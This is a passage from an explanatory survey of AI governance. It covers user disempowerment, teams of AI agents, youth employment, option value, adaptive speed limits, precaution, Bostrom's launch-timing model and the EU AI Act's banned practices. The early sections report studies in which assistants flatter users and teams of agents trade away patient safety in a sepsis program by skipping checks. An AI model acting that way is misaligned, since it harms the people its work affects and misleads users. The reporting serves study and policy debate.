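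Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types. Ratings fell below average where users had apparently acted on the AI's advice or adopted its value judgements, often with regret. But users who had come to believe something false still rated the conversations highly. These ratings lend some support to the worry that customers will prefer assistants that flatter them, and companies use this kind of feedback to train their models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

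Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or Claude may have made fewer simple mistakes for them to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of those they rated. The study covers only Claude, and two of its four authors work for Anthropic.

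### Teams of AI agents

Organisations have begun to give work to several AI agents at once. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same jobs to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Treatment cost $4,000, and treating the 27 patients needed to reach 95% would alone bring the average for the 100 test patients to $1,080.

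Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With Opus 4.1, the gap was only about 5 points. But on a second task, a news recommender that had to balance limiting misinformation against getting views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A company therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

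Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed the missed patients less often, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. For the news recommender, such differences consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and to give the whole team a written safety specification. The study tested only Claude models.

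Agents that work for different people may have no common manager to appoint a safety lead. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this situation in 77 simulated scenarios with models from up to three developers. It compared one agent that served every user with a group of agents that each served one user and could message one another. The table gives the results for two Claude models. For the computing budget and the software queue, the figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient losing out.

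| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for software changes | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic calendar | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, with group food orders and travel bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often.

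The causes of the gap varied. With the computing budget, many agents in larger groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. With the group orders, agents often placed the order before reading the other agents' messages. When the platform blocked this, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers only reran them. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate Opus 5 agents to 95.3%, well above the single agent. The gap is therefore avoidable, but closing it requires someone with enough control over the shared system.

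A single agent for everyone would know every user's business and decide whose request comes first, and the experiment did not measure these drawbacks. The results therefore do not settle the earlier conflict between centralising AI and spreading it. They do show how agents that each serve their own user can produce a result that suits hardly anyone, much as companies do when they automate because their rivals do. But no people took part in the simulations, and human users might have stepped in when an order went wrong.

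### Employment

The economic argument for gradual disempowerment depends on people's work losing its value. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early signs of this in the records of ADP, an American payroll company. Their sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. Since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Fortune (2026) reports that the most exposed occupations shrank by 0.2% in the year to April 2026.

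Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and risen by about 10% in the others. That leaves 19% fewer young people in the exposed occupations than if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. The shortfall came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it mostly to support their own work.

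Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. The exposed occupations had already diverged from the others at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap narrows when the researchers account for education, and national surveys show a smaller one. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers exclude technology firms, both of which favour an AI effect.

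Other researchers find little or no effect. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over the last three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. It concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, finds a link between exposure and falling employment, but only for younger workers, and suggests that the effect on overall unemployment has been slight. These findings are compatible, since a weak economy could be hurting young people in general while AI makes things worse in some occupations.

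The hiring data match the first step of the pyramid replacement that Drago and Laine predict, in which firms stop taking on juniors. There is no sign yet of the next step, in which firms remove more senior staff. Employment of people aged 35 to 40 in the ADP sample grew by 11%, and firms have not adjusted by lowering base pay. However, if junior jobs stay scarce, fewer people will get the practice they need to become experts, and those who do may learn less if AI does the exercises for them.

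### Measuring influence over decades

None of these studies measures whether a society is losing control of its institutions. Most lasted from an hour to a few months and followed individuals or simulated agents. The employment data cover a large economy over several years, but they count jobs, and people can keep their jobs while losing their say over how an organisation runs. The long-term argument also depends on losses in one area causing losses in others, which no study here tracked.

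To study the loss of skills, Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. These trials would be even more useful if they ran for years and recorded how quickly skills return. A hospital can go back to working without AI whenever it needs to if its doctors recover their skills in a week, but not if they need years of retraining.

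Anthropic suggests investigating dependence with interviews, randomised trials and studies that follow users over many conversations. Researchers could then find out whether people who often ask an AI what to do become less able to decide alone, or only ask more during a difficult period.

Institutions could test whether officials are still in control by planting errors in the AI system's advice, since officials who are should catch a reasonable share of them. How often officials overrule the system is harder to interpret, because a low figure could mean either that they have stopped thinking or that the advice is good. A ministry could also run a service without AI for a day and record what fails. Courts and agencies could publish how often citizens succeed in overturning decisions that an AI system helped to make.

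The relevant economic figures are the shares of national income and tax revenue that come from wages. The intelligence curse predicts that as these shares fall, governments will spend less on their citizens' health and education than they can afford. Researchers could test this by comparing countries that adopt AI at different speeds. Like the tests of institutions, this would require figures from before each country came to rely on AI, which nobody can collect afterwards.

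## When is it reasonable to restrict AI before harm is proven?

Firm evidence on lost skills and lost influence may take years to collect, and by then people could depend on AI too heavily to act on that evidence, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts. But a government that acts on every fear will block useful systems. To weigh these risks, economists compare what a society gains by keeping its options open until it knows more with what it gives up in the meantime.

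### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in future. A government that preserves the land can still build on it after learning that few people care about it, but a government that builds first can't restore the wilderness if it turns out to be highly valued. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives preservation an extra value, which planners miss if they ignore the chance to learn more. It can therefore make sense to postpone a project even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs.

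Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for the kind that Arrow and Fisher described: the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more. Option value is therefore no reason to delay a new feature if the company can withdraw it at no cost, or if nobody would learn anything by waiting another year.

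### A pilot or full deployment

Suppose a new AI system has a 90% chance of being good. A good system yields benefits worth 10 a year at full scale, for two years. A bad one yields no benefits and does irreversible harm, H. The expected value of full deployment from the start is therefore 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × H, or 18 − 0.1H.

The alternative is to run a pilot at one-tenth scale in the first year. The pilot brings a tenth of the benefits, risks a tenth of the harm, and reveals whether the system is good. If it is, full deployment follows in the second year. The expected benefits are 0.9 from the pilot and 9 from the second year, so the plan's expected value is 9.9 − 0.01H.

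Compared with full deployment, the pilot gives up 8.1 in expected benefits and avoids 0.09H in expected harm, so it is the better choice when H exceeds 90. The developer may prefer full deployment even above that threshold if it keeps all the benefits but bears only a fifth of the harm.

| Harm (H) | Society: full deployment | Society: pilot | Developer: full deployment | Developer: pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
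| 50 | 13 | 9.4 | 17 | 9.8 |
| 120 | 6 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 9.66 |
| 200 | −2 | 7.9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 500 | −32 | 4.9 | 8 | 8.9 |

At H = 120, full deployment would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test because its net benefit of 6 is positive, but society does better with the pilot. The developer prefers full deployment until H reaches 450 because it doesn't pay for most of the damage. It uses the same probabilities as everyone else, so it need not be reckless or misinformed.

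The pilot is only useful if it catches enough of the bad systems. At H = 120, it must catch at least three-quarters of them to match full deployment. A pilot that misses half is never the best choice, because full deployment is better when H is below 180 and no deployment is better when H is above 180. A small trial could quickly expose a chatbot that recommends wrong drug doses, but it would be much less likely to expose a gradual loss of human influence, since the first organisations to adopt AI tend to do well.

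### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

People learn about a technology by using it, but they may also learn while they wait, as researchers study it or side effects emerge. If a year of research without deployment revealed whether the system in the example was good, waiting would be worth 9, slightly more than the pilot is worth at H = 120. If people learned nothing that year, waiting would be worth 0, because full deployment in the second year would have an expected value of −3 and society would be better off not deploying the system.

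Using an AI system can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a sepsis prediction tool made by the health software company Epic. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has yet to spot the infection.

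The case for delaying AI is weaker when people learn about its harms mainly by using it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) concludes that such learning generally favours faster adoption, because people discover harms sooner and can respond to them. The argument is stronger if they can also reverse adoption.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion with a model in which society learns about the risks over time. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. Although a more productive technology is worth more, it would also do more damage if it turned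 out to be dangerous, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks first. Companies that don't bear all the damage will adopt it too fast. Applying the same rule to every sector would help but would generally not be enough, and Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* (2023) summarises their remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

Companies face a similar choice even when they consider only their own costs. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) describes an "AI waiting paradox" in which technical progress makes AI more valuable to a company but also gives the company more reason to wait, because a system installed now will soon be out of date. A pilot is better than either waiting or deploying immediately if it teaches the company enough and doesn't cost too much. Immediate deployment is best if the system is modular enough for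 the company to benefit from later advances.

### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or the harm. The firm learns at least as much as the regulator. It also bears less of the harm than society does, or takes more of the gain, so it is more willing to take risks.

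Their preferred policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the firm's scale in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. The firm may not exceed the cap, but it pays nothing for staying under it. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would expand if it ran the technology itself, using only what it knows. In the worked example with H = 120, the cap would be one-tenth scale in the first year and full scale in the second if the pilot went well.

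Theorem 1 proves that no policy has a better worst-case result than the speed limit, whatever the firm privately knows and however much keener it is on risk than society. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than run the technology itself, so no policy can guarantee more than the result the regulator would get that way. The harder part of the proof shows that the speed limit never delivers less. A firm that expands right up to the cap produces what the regulator would have chosen. A firm that holds back must have some reason to fear harm, and evidence that worries a risk-loving firm would worry society even more.

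In the example, the developer would refuse to run even the pilot if its private evidence put the chance of harm above 82%, while society would want to refuse above 48%. So whenever the developer refuses, the regulator would agree if it saw the same evidence. But if the developer privately puts the chance at 60%, it will run a pilot that society would reject given the same evidence. The theorem guarantees society only a minimum outcome on average, not the best outcome in every case.

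Theorem 2 shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy among those with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. Governments can seldom bind themselves to a rule, and a firm that expects a rule to change may alter its behaviour to influence the change. A fixed ceiling is hard to defend after good news arrives, whereas an adaptive limit already specifies how to respond to it. Amodei's proposal to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one is also a speed limit, but a fixed wait would not adapt to what people learn during it.

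The results depend heavily on the assumption that the firm is always more willing to take risks than society. A hospital that fears lawsuits may adopt a good diagnostic tool too slowly, and a speed limit wouldn't correct that. The assumption that the firm can't scale back down fits open-weight models better than hosted ones. The results also assume there is only one firm, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits. Finally, the regulator must know enough about the possible harm to calculate the cap and must be able to enforce it. The theorems support a certain form of rule but don't determine how strict the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that, along with who sets the cap and how it is enforced, to democratic debate. They also think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful models have taught people a great deal without causing significant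 harm.

Another reason to go slowly, which their main argument leaves out, is that extra time lets people make a technology safer or prepare for it. They show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, provided that this doesn't get easier as the technology grows.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has a rule called the precautionary principle, which comes in weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Under this version, an AI developer would have to show that a system was safe before deploying it.

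Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Sunstein also cites a worry that strict limits on arsenic in American tap water might put small water companies out of business and leave people to dig private wells containing even more arsenic. Each restriction creates a risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks would forbid the restriction too.

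The objection applies to AI. A hospital that banned AI from breast screening to protect its doctors' skills might miss cancers, judging by the Swedish trial. Keeping driverless cars off the road is also risky if they crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo's own data suggest.

Sunstein thinks the strong precautionary principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain, and they pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind. They can therefore focus on identifiable patients harmed by an AI system, who may sue, and overlook those whom an unapproved system would have saved, who usually never learn of it.

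However, Sunstein does not object to the weak version and suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. His later article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) supports more precaution. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, he wants them to give up some benefits now to keep an "option" to prevent it later. He also supports special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. His own objection does not apply to this approach as long as regulators count the benefits given up. In the worked example, society gives up 8.1 in benefits for the pilot.

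### The cost of delay

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. Arrow and Fisher's government can build next year instead of today, but a patient who dies in the meantime gains nothing from a later cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses this point to argue for speed. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cure diseases and reverse ageing. Critics have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to operating on a heart patient who will die without surgery and might die during it.

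In his simplest calculation, people today have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If launching it had a probability x of killing everyone, it would still increase life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

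Bostrom then supposes that safety research lowers the risk every year, and asks how long to wait. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which it falls, m₀ is the present death rate of 1/40 a year, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives the following delays.

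| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | None | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait is unnecessary when safety research progresses quickly, and can be pointless when it progresses very slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, the best option under the formula is to launch immediately. In the case with the 9.4-year wait, the chance of killing everyone would still be about 19% at launch. By then, another year of waiting would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than the safety research would save.

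In more realistic versions of the model, the delays get longer if people care less about the distant future or value each extra year of life less than the one before, and shorter if society gives priority to the old and sick. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after sufficiently capable systems exist, because researchers can then study the systems themselves. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then, in many cases, pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. If safety tests are informative, he would launch once the results are good rather than on a fixed date. This policy is close to an adaptive speed limit, and it restricts AI before anyone has proved harm.

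The calculation counts only people alive now. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be justified if they lowered the risk of extinction and future generations also counted. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, which counting years of life doesn't capture. Bostrom replied that his approach could be one part of a broader ethical view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. His objection is partly factual, because concern for people alive today also favours delay if the risk is high and safety research can lower it.

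Bostrom's figures also apply to few of the limits that governments consider. A pause that delayed every later medical advance by a day would allow another day of deaths that AI could have prevented, but a ban on social scoring probably wouldn't delay any cures. A badly designed pause could also cause deaths without reducing the risk, for example by moving the work to less careful developers. Bostrom says that his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

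### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of many restrictions on AI, though they don't expect superintelligence to save anyone. They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, that will transform society over decades. Electricity barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Organisations likewise have to adapt to AI, and safety rules slow its spread further in areas such as medicine. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

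Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the probabilities that arguments for precaution often rely on. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, so forecasters give personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

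Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and recover. It includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defences against cyberattacks and a healthy free press. Many of these measures would help however AI develops. Nonproliferation means limiting who has powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models. They think this is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure. If most applications run on the same few models, one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

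The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not of safety, because AI models develop dangerous abilities that even their makers don't foresee. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that precaution is sometimes justified, but needs stronger reasons when a measure burdens people who didn't cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They point to the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

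They also concede that AI could give attackers an advantage for a while, because an attacker can use a new model at once, without waiting for a company to reorganise. Schools, hospitals and power grids would be at particular risk. They accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, but they expect the benefit to be brief because open-weight models would soon catch up.

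Resilience depends on being able to recover, so it works less well against harms that nobody can undo. It also requires steady public investment, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this so far. The Hugging Face break-in also challenges their view that risks arise mainly when AI is put to use in the world, because slow adoption by customers would not have stopped an unreleased prototype.

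### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how likely serious harm is. In the worked example, if the system has a 90% chance of being good, the pilot is worthwhile once H exceeds 90. At 50% the threshold falls to 10, and at 99% it rises to 990. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree about a restriction because one is slightly more optimistic about the system. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has data to settle such estimates for an AI catastrophe, but that lack of data also makes it hard to show that the risk is negligible.

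A society that adopts AI slowly has more time to learn, even if it passes no new laws. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the arguments for expecting fast or slow diffusion. Those who expect fast diffusion argue that AI can help to automate its own adoption, so earlier technologies are a poor guide. Those who expect slow diffusion point to regulation, liability and the time that organisations need to change. The lack of widespread job losses so far fits slow diffusion, but AI's rapid takeover of coding at leading AI companies shows that some sectors can change within a few years. Users can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved a great deal since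 then.

People also disagree about whether signs of serious harm would appear while AI use was still limited and reversible. If they would, Gans's argument for learning through use is strong, and regulators can tighten the rules when problems arise. But wider use may reveal the harm too late if a system behaves well in a pilot and becomes dangerous only at scale, or if people slowly lose the ability to manage without AI.

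Finally, whether a restriction is reasonable depends partly on how much time it would provide and what people would do with that time. A three-month delay could be valuable if hospitals used it to fix security flaws before attackers had access to a new model. If nobody used the time to fix or learn anything, the restriction would only postpone the benefits and the harm.

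## Which tasks should AI never be given, or only under conditions?

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if the evidence could change the decision. Some people believe that certain tasks should stay with humans however well AI performs them, so a successful pilot would not persuade them. Others would hand over almost any task once AI does it better than people. Most laws fall between these positions, forbidding a use in general but allowing it for some purposes or under supervision.

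### Weizenbaum and Moor

In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he accepted that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions and might get some of them right, but he argued that nobody should give them such tasks because they would always decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He considered a computer's intelligence, however great, alien to human concerns.

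In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor argues that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who lives there. For Moor, only testing can show how well a computer decides. Its record is enough when the standards are clear, as in betting on horses, but people also need to examine its reasons when the standards are fuzzy, as in grading students. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended drugs for infections, could show which of its 200 or so rules had led to its advice. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

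Moor also rejects three rules for limiting which decisions computers make. The first would reserve for people any decision they want to make themselves, but Moor thinks saving many lives through better diagnosis would matter more than the pleasure of deciding. The second would reserve any decision that people make better than computers, but some work is so dull or dangerous that a slightly worse machine is preferable. The third would forbid any computer decision that people can't override. Moor imagines computer-driven cars that crash far less often than human drivers, except when passengers take over, which would be a good argument for removing the override.

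The only decisions Moor would never leave to computers are those about our basic goals and values, and the priorities among them. People judge a computer by whether it serves those goals, so if it could change them, they would have nothing left to judge it by. Moor thought this would rule out very little. Deborah Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that values and computer decisions are too intertwined to separate. The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues supports Johnson, because the program the agents wrote also set how many missed infections to accept for a saving. Read strictly, Moor's prohibition would cover much routine software.

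### Dignity, reasons, accountability and error

Some arguments from dignity are about a system's purpose. Like the Global Call for AI Red Lines, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) demands outright prohibitions. It distinguishes harms that better design can reduce from harms inherent in a system's purpose, and puts social scoring and mass biometric surveillance in the second group because they treat people as objects to be controlled. Better AI would not answer this objection, since a more accurate scoring system would control people more effectively. But the objection would apply equally to clerks who scored citizens by hand, so it is a reason not to do the task at all, rather than to give it to people instead of AI.

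Other arguments from dignity concern who makes the decision. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that a computer might know that killing is wrong but could never feel the full weight of that fact, because it is not conscious and has never suffered. This objection would apply however accurate computers became, but not if they became conscious. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers do, banning it would mean accepting more civilian deaths. Someone might accept additional deaths to keep humans in charge of decisions in war but not in cancer screening, so the argument also has to explain which decisions are grave enough to need a human.

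A person refused a loan or sentenced to prison may want reasons from another person. EU data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. Moor thought a computer might one day offer outstanding justifications, including legal precedents and even a theory of justice. But a language model can give a fluent explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, unlike MYCIN, whose explanations listed the rules that had produced its advice. Even an honest and accurate AI would not satisfy someone who wants to plead their case to a human with the authority to relent. A right to appeal to a person would satisfy them without banning the AI, provided that person doesn't simply defer to it.

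Accountability is a problem because, as Moor notes, nobody can sue a computer. Better performance does not change this, but legislators can make the company that deploys the system liable for its mistakes, so in civilian life the problem is usually a reason to set conditions on AI use rather than ban it. It is a stronger argument against autonomous weapons, because a war crimes conviction usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind, and a commander whose normally reliable weapon kills civilians may not have had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* raises the question of whether letting a computer decide is negligent. Once AI clearly outperforms people at a task, courts may also have to ask whether it was negligent not to use it.

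Of the reasons to ban AI from a task, the danger of error is the one that AI progress is most likely to remove. Regulators often ban products because they are dangerous. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, cite American bans on lawn darts, after only a few deaths, and on powdered medical gloves. A ban on AI for this reason should end when the danger does. However, a lower average error rate is not always enough to justify lifting it, because one flaw in a widely used model can simultaneously affect every hospital that uses it. The ban should therefore specify what evidence would lift it, including evidence about the worst cases.

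### The European Union's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains the best-known list of banned AI uses. Eight bans took effect in February 2025. Two more, on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material, took effect in December 2026. The table summarises all ten, based on *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

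| Prohibited practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if it distorts their decisions and causes significant harm, or is likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Applies only if it distorts their behaviour and causes significant harm, or is likely to |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Developers may offer tools that can do this if it is not the intended purpose and the safeguards are adequate |
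| Making child sexual abuse material | The same rule on safeguards, plus some defences under national law |
| Social scoring | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated area of life |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces from the internet or CCTV for recognition databases | Applies only to untargeted scraping |
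| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality from biometric data | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism and suspects in serious crimes |

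Before police can use the exceptions for live identification, their country must pass a law allowing it. A judge or independent authority must also approve each use, although in an emergency the police can start immediately and apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for, and nobody may make a decision that has a harmful legal effect on someone based only on the system's output.

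Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the two new bans took effect, the Commission used a separate law on online services to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services. App stores may be easier for regulators to reach than hundreds of small developers.

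EU member states disagreed about adding prohibitions. In comments collected by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported a ban on AI systems that enable such images, while Finland opposed new prohibitions, arguing that they would delay the other amendments and give companies less notice of the rules.

### How definitions narrow a ban

A single word can decide whether a ban applies. The police ban covers "real-time" identification, which the Act defines as identification without significant delay. It does not apply if officers record a demonstration and search the footage for faces the next day, although the effect on the marchers may be much the same. Nor does it apply to a shop that scans its customers' faces, because it covers only law enforcement, but data protection law may still stop the shop. The ban on predicting crime covers systems that rely "solely" on profiling or personality, so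 a developer could try to avoid it by adding other information.

The Commission's guidelines draw similarly fine distinctions. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, software counts as recognising emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. Detecting a driver's tiredness is also allowed because tiredness is a physical state, which keeps a useful safety device legal. But an employer could buy a system that only records how often staff smile, then have a manager infer from the records whether they are happy, which the AI isn't allowed to do.

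The two newest bans depend heavily on safeguards. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that an image generator is banned only if it is intended to make fake nudes, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and the developer lacks adequate safeguards. A ban on every generator able to produce a fake nude could cover almost every capable image model. But these conditions may leave a gap when a developer publishes an open-weight model with good safeguards and someone removes them at home to make a fake nude of a colleague. The ban may not apply to the developer, because removing the safeguards took significant work, or to the user, because the Act's duties for users do not cover purely personal activity, though criminal law may still apply to the user.

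The EU's AI Act classes many uses that fall just outside its bans as "high-risk" and sets conditions on them, such as human oversight. The EU has postponed most of these requirements to December 2027 or August 2028, so until then a company whose AI use falls just outside a ban may face few of the Act's other rules.

The manipulation ban is also poorly suited to preventing the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It applies only when manipulation causes significant harm and leads a person to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It may be impossible to prove that an assistant that flatters millions of users a little each day has caused either.

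### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

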